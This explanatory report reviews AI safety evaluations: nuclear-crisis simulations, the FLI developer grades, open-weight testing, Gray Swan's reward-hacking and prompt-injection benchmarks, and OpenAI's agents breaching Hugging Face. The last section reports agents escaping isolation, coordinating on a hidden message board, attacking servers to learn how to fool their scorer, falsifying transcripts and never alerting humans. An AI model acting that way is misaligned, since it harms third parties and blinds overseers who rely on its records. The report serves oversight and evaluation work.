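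In May 2026, shortly before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* described a follow-up study of how seven American and Chinese models make nuclear decisions. DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time. DeepSeek and Qwen each chose to threaten nuclear use about 20% of the time, more often than any of the other models.

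The commentary presents escalation as a problem with Chinese models in particular, but the original benchmark doesn't support that. The commentary acknowledges that Llama and Gemini, both American, were about as escalatory as Qwen2. The nuclear results fit the claim better, but two model families are a small basis for a conclusion about a country's industry. The commentary also doesn't say which versions CSIS tested, so a policymaker can't tell whether the results apply to models now in use.

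### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, used newer models and a very different method in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number for his analysis, up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew the change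 was an accident.

The table shows the share of games in which each model reached four levels of escalation:

| Model | Nuclear alerts or posturing | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

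GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. Its typical peak of escalation was 175 without one and 900 with one. Against the other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of the eight with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 6% of the time (calculated here from Payne's published win counts). Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, the jump in escalation is large enough to justify his advice that safety tests should vary the time available.

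Public accounts make some of the study's findings sound firmer or more alarming than they do in the paper. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) says that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. In the paper, 95% is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and demonstrations. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans in the same scenarios, but no humans played in Payne's tournament. Payne does cite an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, which found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

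### What a game shows and a questionnaire misses

A simulation can reveal behaviour that develops over time, such as a model building trust and then exploiting it, which a test made up of separate questions can't detect. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the middle of the range, where tactical nuclear use begins, they exceeded its announcements 70% of the time. Separate questions could also have missed GPT-5.2's change under pressure, since a model that looks restrained when answering a single question may act differently on the last turn before a defeat.

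The fixed-choice test is better for comparisons. Researchers can change only the country's name and see whether the advice differs, which Payne could not do with two fictional powers. They can also put the same questions to every model. In a game, each model faces situations that its opponent helped create, so one aggressive player can make another look aggressive too. Jensen and colleagues add that simulations are too cumbersome for developers to repeat routinely while building a model.

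Payne's rules may also have encouraged escalation. Every game ended with a winner, which gave the models little reason to compromise, and he told them that one of the leaders was unpredictable. A model playing a reckless leader may give cautious advice when an official asks for it.

Claude's results varied widely between tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the least escalatory models in the CSIS benchmark, while Payne called Claude Sonnet 4 "a calculating hawk". ChinaTalk's *$25k Contest*, which invited entries for new foreign-policy tests, reported that Claude often chose peace over victory in *Diplomacy*, a board game about alliances and betrayal. These results don't contradict each other, because they come from different tests and different versions of Claude, but no single one is enough to call a model a hawk or a dove.

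### From a model's answer to a government's decision

A model's advice can depend on how an official words the question. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which models gave inconsistent recommendations in wargames when the wording changed but the meaning didn't. They tried to reduce the problem by having people review the scenarios, but a review can't show how much a score would change if the same scenarios were phrased differently. They also tested only in English. A difference of a few points between two models should therefore carry little weight, but the gap between 17% and 45% is harder to attribute to wording.

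Even a stable score would not show whether a model gives good advice. Most people would probably want a model to reject force in the border scenario, but in the mobilisation scenario the most peaceful answer is to accept a rival's demands, which might invite more of them. A model that never recommended force would get the lowest possible escalation score but could be a dangerous adviser to a country under attack. CSIS's commentaries call escalatory answers "troubling", but that is a political judgement that can't be derived from the benchmark. Giving the same scenarios to diplomats and officers, as Jensen and colleagues suggest, would at least show how far models' answers differ from professional opinion.

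The differences between countries are a little easier to interpret, because an official can ask why the model gives different advice on identical facts. Sometimes there is a good reason, such as a difference in military strength or alliances. Without such a reason, the difference is a fault, whatever level of escalation the official prefers.

The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on conflict resolution, instead graded the quality of written advice. It gave six models three real-world scenarios and scored their answers on ten dimensions. *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports that the models had improved in a year, but none reached the pass mark of 50 points. This test is closer to how an official would use a chatbot, although the result depends on IFIT's view of what good advice contains.

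None of these tests includes the people who would receive the advice. In a government, analysts check facts, lawyers and military staff raise objections, and a leader may reject every option. The United States and China both said in 2024 that humans would retain authority over nuclear launches. CSIS raises the more realistic concern that a model could narrow the range of options officials consider. Testing this would take a randomised trial like RAND's, with teams of officials in place of the would-be attackers. Until someone runs such a trial, an escalation score can justify testing a model further before using it, but it can't show how much the model would raise the risk of war.

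Developers' safety frameworks give this risk little attention. None of the three categories that OpenAI tracks covers a model's advice in a diplomatic crisis, so no capability threshold applies to it. OpenAI could still test such advice outside the framework. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) argues that researchers in technical AI governance should make statecraft a priority test case.

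CSIS's *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy* points out that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposes places to test AI in fields such as health care and farming, but not foreign policy. The paper recommends that NIST add foreign-policy benchmarks and that think tanks help design them. CSIS, as a think tank, and Scale AI, which promotes itself as the leading evaluation partner for advanced models, could both benefit. Their interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for a foreign ministry to have its own staff write some of the scenarios and decide which answers would be unacceptable before seeing any model's answers.

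## Grading developers from public documents

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, gives the leading developers letter grades twice a year, based mostly on public information. RAND's trials, the biology tests and CSIS's crisis scenarios all measured what models do. RAND's security levels concern developers, but RAND did not rate any of them.

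The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine developers. Anthropic came first with a C+. Each letter grade depends on several judgements that a reader of the headlines won't see.

### From evidence to grades

FLI's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
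| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, uplift trials, outside testing |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the published framework identifies, measures and treats risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
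| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for model behaviour, incident reports, positions on regulation |

The evidence included system cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. FLI also sent each developer a 35-question survey on matters that companies rarely disclose, such as whistleblowing policies and financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

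Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each developer one letter for each domain they were assigned. They didn't score the indicators separately, and FLI set no weights, so one reviewer could treat a missing whistleblowing policy as decisive while another barely counted it. FLI converted the letters to numbers, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domains:

S = (1/6) × Σ Gᵈ

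where S is a developer's overall score and Gᵈ is the average grade from the reviewers of domain d. Each domain therefore counts equally, whether it has four indicators or ten.

FLI keeps the individual grades confidential. This may make it easier for reviewers to be frank about powerful companies, but it also hides how much they disagreed. An average of 2.0 could come from three Cs or from an A, a C and an F. FLI could publish the spread of grades without revealing who gave which grade.

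Some of the disagreement appears in the reviewers' comments. Reviewers had equally little information about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, but some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the lack of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

### The scores and the letters

| Developer | Score | Overall | Dec. 2025 | Risk | Harms | Frameworks | Existential | Governance | Information |
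|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
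| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The letters follow the grade-point scale of American universities, on which a B− is 2.7, a C+ is 2.3 and a C is 2.0. FLI evidently treats each value as the minimum for its letter, because Anthropic received a C+ with a score of 2.66, which is much closer to a B−.

OpenAI scored 2.28, which is 0.02 points short of a C+. The scorecard lists this as a C, down from a C+ in December, but the text of the results chapter lists the same score as a C+. A C+ requires a score of at least 2.3 and below 2.7, so OpenAI's score fell by at least 0.02 points and by less than 0.42.

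A change of 0.02 is tiny given how the index calculates scores. If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, OpenAI would have received 42 grades, and raising three of them by one step, such as from a C to a C+, would have restored its previous letter grade. Not every reviewer graded every domain, so each grade counted for more, and raising two might have been enough.

The assessment also changed between editions. Robert Trager of Oxford University joined the panel, and FLI added two indicators on current harms, one on serious incidents and one on military use. Under current harms, reviewers raised a lawsuit in which a family alleges that OpenAI weakened ChatGPT's safeguards before their son's suicide. OpenAI's score could therefore have dropped even if the company's behavior had not changed. FLI did not publish a score based on the old indicators, which would have shown how much the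 new ones affected the result.

Other changes are too large to be explained by a small shift across a grade boundary. xAI and DeepSeek both had a D in December, so xAI must have lost at least 0.35 points and DeepSeek at least 0.53. Part of xAI's fall may come from having less evidence to grade, because it failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition. Meta's rise from D to D+, however, could be as small as 0.02 points.

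The finding that no developer earned better than a C+ also depends on how FLI converts scores to letters. If FLI had given each developer the nearest letter, six of the nine grades would have been higher, Anthropic would have had a B−, and only Mistral would have failed. Either rule is acceptable, but the scores are more informative than the letters. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are only 0.01 apart, which is too close to distinguish them even by score.

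Equal weighting of the domains matters more. The existential safety domain lowered every leading developer's average, and FLI says that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. Without it, Anthropic would have averaged about 2.9, a B−, and OpenAI between 2.4 and 2.5, a C+. (FLI publishes only letters for the domains, so these figures are estimates that allow for the range each letter covers.) The order of the developers would hardly change. The index is therefore better evidence of how developers rank than of their absolute performance, which FLI intends its grades to measure.

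### What documents can establish

Public documents are good evidence of what developers have promised. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached specified dangers, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Anyone can check this by comparing old and new versions of the companies' safety frameworks. They can also check the reviewers' complaint that OpenAI's framework lets its leaders override its internal Safety Advisory Group.

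Grades based on public documents are weaker evidence of what a developer does than of what it discloses. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and that companies control what they disclose, so it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also accepts that its approach may undervalue safety culture, that its benchmarks and incident records probably understate current harm, and that its panelists' backgrounds shape their judgements.

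These limits affect even some of the report's firmest statements. FLI writes that no company conducts human uplift trials for the flagship models in the index, but public documents and survey answers can only show that no company has reported one. The distinction matters most for the developers with the lowest grades. An F usually means that the reviewers found almost nothing to assess, so a developer that did careful work in secret would get the same grade as one that did none.

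The index omits some important subjects. FLI says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely publish this. The index therefore does not measure whether a developer meets RAND's SL2 or SL3, and a developer could rank near the top even if a criminal group could steal its weights.

The survey fills some gaps but gives developers a reason to answer vaguely. OpenAI was the only developer to explain how its external testing relates to its internal use of models. It said that outside testing was completed only after a period of broad use inside the company, and that no written policy requires it to notify any outside body about serious incidents. FLI criticized OpenAI on both points and recommended changes. The criticisms were fair, but a developer that said nothing on these points would have avoided them.

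Comparing companies from different countries is also difficult. Chinese developers publish fewer voluntary commitments, and FLI suggests that this may partly reflect China's regulatory system, in which companies respond to binding rules and draft standards instead. FLI gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain so they would not judge Chinese companies purely by American practice. But one of the ten information-sharing indicators is participation in a reporting scheme set up by the G7, which does not include China. FLI notes this on the evidence sheet and lets each reviewer decide how to account for it.

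### An examiner with a cause

FLI campaigns on the subject it grades. FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, said when the July edition came out that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. One reviewer, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement on FLI's website. Another, Sneha Revanur, runs the advocacy group Encode.

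FLI says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Such reviewers can still hold strong views, as people who have studied a danger for years usually do. Seven equally qualified people who thought losing control of AI was unlikely might have given very different grades for existential safety. Readers cannot test this from the published material, because the panel has few obvious sceptics and the individual grades are secret.

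Two indicators concern FLI's own activities. One records whether a developer answered FLI's survey. The other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by FLI, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. FLI argues that endorsing the statement publicly commits people to restraint and puts global safety ahead of competition.

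The effect on the grades seems to have been small. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, but it got a D for information sharing, the same as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which did neither. If reviewers had weighted all ten indicators in that domain equally, going from an F to an A+ on these two would have raised a developer's overall score by about 0.14. That is enough to change the letter grade of a developer near a boundary, but not to move one from the bottom of the table to the top.

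The survey indicator is defensible because answering questions is a form of transparency. The statement indicator is harder to justify because agreeing with FLI about policy is not a safety practice. A developer could test its models thoroughly, report every incident and still think a ban is bad policy, perhaps because it doubts that other countries would comply. FLI could report the endorsements without grading them.

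The survey may have mattered more for the evidence it produced. Google DeepMind and Meta, for example, used it to share details of whistleblowing policies that they had not published. The five developers that answered the survey ranked above the four that did not. Answering may have improved a developer's ranking, but a developer with good policies also has more reason to answer.

FLI argues that the index turns scattered commitments and claims into a comparable picture, and that keeping the indicators largely stable shows how each developer changes over time. Sabina Nong, who works on the index, told Scripps News for *AI safety report warns industry is 'structurally unprepared' for rising risks* (2025) that the stronger companies were separating from the rest by "doing more in a publicly transparent way". Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies,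 although he has an obvious interest in saying so. The best argument for the index is probably that FLI publishes its evidence sheets, so a reader who distrusts the panel can use the sheets alone.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral, a French developer, finished last. It told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models like its own, whose business customers can build in the safety controls they need. It added that letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that models open to independent scrutiny are a check on that risk.

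The complaint has some basis. One indicator asks whether a developer stops users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), the evidence sheet for the previous edition, recorded developers that kept their weights private as protecting them. Its entry for Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick read "No tamper-resistant safeguards". No indicator is devoted to the benefits of open weights, although one on support for outside safety research takes account of access to models.

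But releasing its model weights explains little of Mistral's low score. With equal weighting, full marks for protection against fine-tuning would have raised its overall score by at most 0.08, and it would still have finished last. Z.ai, which also releases its weights, got a C− for current harms, while Mistral got an F. Mistral also signed an international commitment in 2024 to publish a safety framework, which it could have done while still releasing its weights, but FLI found that it had not.

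Mistral is right on the wider point that outsiders can test open models more freely. That is a reason to judge such models by whether anyone has tested them properly, which RAND had done two months earlier.

### RAND's checklist for open-weight models

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that evaluation practices designed mainly for closed models overlook risks specific to open ones. They propose "proportional evaluation" and check how developers evaluated the open-weight models released from January 2025 to April 2026. Of 37 model families, only one met all four of their criteria (PE1 to PE4), and most met none.

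Stephen Casper, one of the RAND researchers, helped write *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a longer account of why open-weight models are different. The paper points out that people can modify these models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. Each of these facts changes what a useful test has to cover.

Users can modify an open-weight model, so a test of the released version may reveal little about the version an attacker would use. An evaluator needs to try retraining the model to remove its refusals and then measure what the altered model can do. The evaluator cannot count on the content filters and account bans that protect a hosted service, because nobody oversees the model's use. The evaluator also has to finish before release, because a developer that later discovers a problem can withdraw or patch a closed model within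 hours but cannot recall copies of an open-weight one.

RAND's abstract does not define PE1 to PE4, so these three requirements may not match its criteria. But they show why an ordinary system card is a poor fit for an open release. GPT-6.2 Astra's production safeguards made up for an early version's weak refusals in SecureBio's tests, but an attacker with an open-weight model would leave such safeguards out.

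Proper testing is expensive. According to the same paper on open technical problems, tests that involve tampering can be especially hard because fine-tuning takes so much computing power and there are thousands of models to evaluate. These costs may help explain why so few families met RAND's criteria, but they are a poor excuse for a developer that could afford to train a frontier model.

A checklist avoids some of the problems of a grade. It requires no averaging, no grade boundary between 2.28 and 2.3, and no weighing of a whistleblowing policy against a benchmark score. Someone who disputes the result can argue about one criterion for one family. Somebody still has to choose the criteria and decide what counts as meeting them, but those judgements are easier to identify.

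A checklist treats a near miss and a complete failure the same, and it assesses the testing rather than the model. A small model with little ability in biology or hacking might be harmless even if its developer tested nothing, while a very capable model could meet every criterion for good testing and still be dangerous. RAND's finding means that for most of these model families, people relying on the developer's evaluation would not know whether a model was harmless or dangerous.

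The US government may not be filling the gap either. In August, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excluded open-weight models, including Chinese ones that American companies widely use.

### SaferAI and Berkeley

SaferAI, a research nonprofit, rates developers' published safety frameworks. It looks at how a developer identifies risks, whether it turns them into measurable thresholds, what it does to reduce them, and who is responsible. Its ratings are much narrower in scope than FLI's and leave out lobbying, privacy and military contracts, which makes them more useful to readers who only want to know whether a framework is well designed.

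FLI took the four indicators in its index's safety-frameworks domain from SaferAI and drew on the evidence SaferAI had collected, although FLI's own reviewers did the scoring. The index and SaferAI's ratings are therefore not independent. If they rank developers similarly, each is only weak confirmation of the other, because an omission in SaferAI's evidence could affect both.

Researchers at UC Berkeley assessed four developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) in April 2026 against a list of high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), they found that the four followed the practices to varying degrees and called for stronger documentation and controls, including in risk assessment and in how developers manage models after release. FLI ranked these four developers highest, so the assessment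 is most useful to someone choosing among the leaders. It does not cover the five developers that FLI graded D− or F.

FLI, SaferAI and Berkeley all find that even the leading developers have gaps in their risk management. They used overlapping sets of public documents, so their agreement mainly confirms what those documents contain.

### Testing conduct instead

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, runs models on its own tests and publishes the results regardless of what the developer has disclosed. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

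One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Gray Swan puts agents through 25 scenarios of ordinary work and reports the average share of runs in which they cheat. According to iAfrica's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time.

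The results so far fit FLI's ranking, but Google DeepMind's do not. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, more than xAI's Grok, although FLI ranked Google third and gave xAI an F. Gray Swan found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0%. The two models came from the same company, with the same safety framework and whistleblowing policy, yet one cheated almost eight times as often as the other. A customer could not use a company-wide grade to choose between them. eWeek similarly points out that FLI's scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

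The ranking also depends on which risk is measured. Google's models did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. iAfrica reported that Gemini 4 Argon was compromised in 2.3% of cases within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. For a buyer whose agents will read emails from strangers, prompt injection matters more than reward hacking.

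SaferAI has also tested how models behave, and the contrast there is even sharper. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that SaferAI set it, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. FLI had praised Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers, and Z.ai was the only Chinese developer to answer the survey, but a transparent developer can still release a model that helps with dangerous tasks.

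A company can also behave badly despite good disclosure. FLI's reviewers gave Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks for quality, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it. The reviewers learned of this case from news reports rather than Meta's own documents, which is a good reason for graders to read both.

Disclosure is still useful in itself. OpenAI admitted that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles. Customers then knew what to check, even though the admission did not make the models safer. When developers publish their methods, others can also find mistakes in them. Governments need a company's promises in writing to check whether it keeps them.

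Behavioural tests have weaknesses that document reviews avoid. A model may recognise the test and behave better than usual, and a low rate in a single attempt can look more reassuring than it is. Gray Swan found that one attempt at getting help with chemical weapons got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time and past Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% of the time. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 50 times would succeed at least once with a probability of about 51% against Astra and 95% against Neon:

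P = 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

where p is the rate for a single attempt. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may notice a persistent user and ban the account, so these figures are only illustrations. But iAfrica reported that the tracker did find that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

Gray Swan's neutrality deserves as much scrutiny as FLI's. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, leads the OpenAI board committee that has the final say on releasing new models, according to a September report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). OpenAI's newest model then came first in Gray Swan's test of reward hacking. Gray Swan is also releasing 12 new safety benchmarks that it developed with Nvidia, whose models it grades, though it has not graded them leniently so far. Gray Swan says it pays for its public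 evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nothing suggests that the results are wrong, but because the test items are secret, outsiders can't rerun the benchmark to check, whereas FLI's critics can read its evidence sheets and grade the developers themselves.

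## Outside investigators at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

People who grade documents or test released products can't see how unreleased models behave on a developer's own computers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate this after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was running took control of parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers to share. OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to contact one another and get online.

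Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its part in the intrusion on 21 July, a day after making the connection. In its later technical report, OpenAI said that agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but that the incident had not affected OpenAI's customer data.

### Three visits

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the outside investigators' account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice.

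| Visit | Agent transcripts available | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | The full record of the agents' messages arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The investigators found that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | They had a nearly complete set, and discovered that agents had falsified some records |

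A transcript records everything one agent did and its chain of thought, which is the text a model writes as it works through a problem. OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much this selection covered, the investigators drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI traced six of the 15 in its own search, and estimated from a larger check that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

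OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple keyword search that the investigators could follow. This time they traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set, 93 of them to the exact action. METR concludes that the set includes the agents behind "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. That is a fair best estimate, although sampling error alone would allow a true figure of about 95%. Some transcripts also have gaps, so METR estimates that it could see a bit over 90% of the activity.

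If the investigation had ended on 31 July, as planned, METR would have published an account based on less than a third of the activity and would not have known about the falsified records. OpenAI deserves much of the credit for avoiding this, because it could have refused the extra visits. The episode also shows that readers learn little from a statement that outsiders "had access" to a company's records, unless those outsiders could check what was missing.

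### What the agents did, and why

Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

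According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", and stealing the answers to the tasks was a secondary motive. Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They therefore looked for clues in Hugging Face's systems about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

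The agents were wrong about the scorer in OpenAI's version of the test. It did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks.

METR's evidence on motive comes from the agents' written reasoning. It had a model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
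|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting their target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents gave several reasons. When the model had to label each agent with one main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and thinks the two motives were often hard to separate. It is therefore safe to say that nearly all of these agents were interested in the scorer, but less certain that the scorer mattered more to them than finding answers. Chains of thought are also imperfect evidence, because what a model writes may not match the process that produces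 its behaviour.

The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this rarely stopped them. METR describes one agent that refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, even though the agents were already using systems they had broken into. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that thought about alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

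Agents deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the examples METR found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents' reasoning about falsifying transcripts concerned the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of a wish to deceive people. But METR says it can't rule out having missed skilful falsification, which would be harder to find.

### OpenAI's version

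OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August. METR produced its report jointly with Redwood, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises it for Redwood's readers in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that two independent research firms had issued technical reports, which could suggest two separate investigations. OpenAI's report also drew on the joint investigation, and all three organisations worked mainly from records that OpenAI held. Agreement between the accounts is therefore weaker confirmation than if they had used separate evidence.

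They do agree on which models were involved, on the order of events, and on the importance of impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that agents can't complete 30% to 40% of its tasks in the intended way. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A task no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved (calculated here from OpenAI's figures). OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to use the board.

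OpenAI published two slightly different accounts of the agents' motives on the same day. Its technical report says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary for a wider audience, is closer to METR's account. It says that most agents already had the correct flag, and that in many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face because of a scorer they imagined.

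The difference affects what a developer should fix. If the agents attacked mainly to get answers, removing impossible tasks and hiding the solutions better would take away much of the reason to attack. If they attacked mainly to fool the scorer, the same behaviour could appear in any test where a model speculates about how its work will be graded, including tests with no answers to steal.

OpenAI's and METR's accounts of falsified records are harder to reconcile. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, but METR found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means a different set of logs. However, METR guesses that if OpenAI had used a scoring model, that model would have read transcripts like the ones METR received. The joint report doesn't settle this, because METR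 did not see OpenAI's report before publication and checking OpenAI's claims was outside its remit. Policymakers should ask OpenAI about it directly, because developers increasingly rely on such records to monitor their agents.

OpenAI's report covers more than METR's, and some of it is unflattering. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents were using a message board and had got online without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using such a board, and staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated it, but the leaders handling the incident did not realise the significance of the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI admits that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

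OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the history of its own missed warnings, but METR had no mandate to examine that history. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but as one of the outside experts retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers. Readers therefore depend largely on OpenAI's own account of the warnings it missed.

### What a test of the released model would have missed

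OpenAI never sold access to the model behind most of the attack, so no customer or outside laboratory could have tested it. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but usually with safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for these evaluations. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. If this preliminary result is roughly right, an outsider testing the product would have seen very little of the behaviour.

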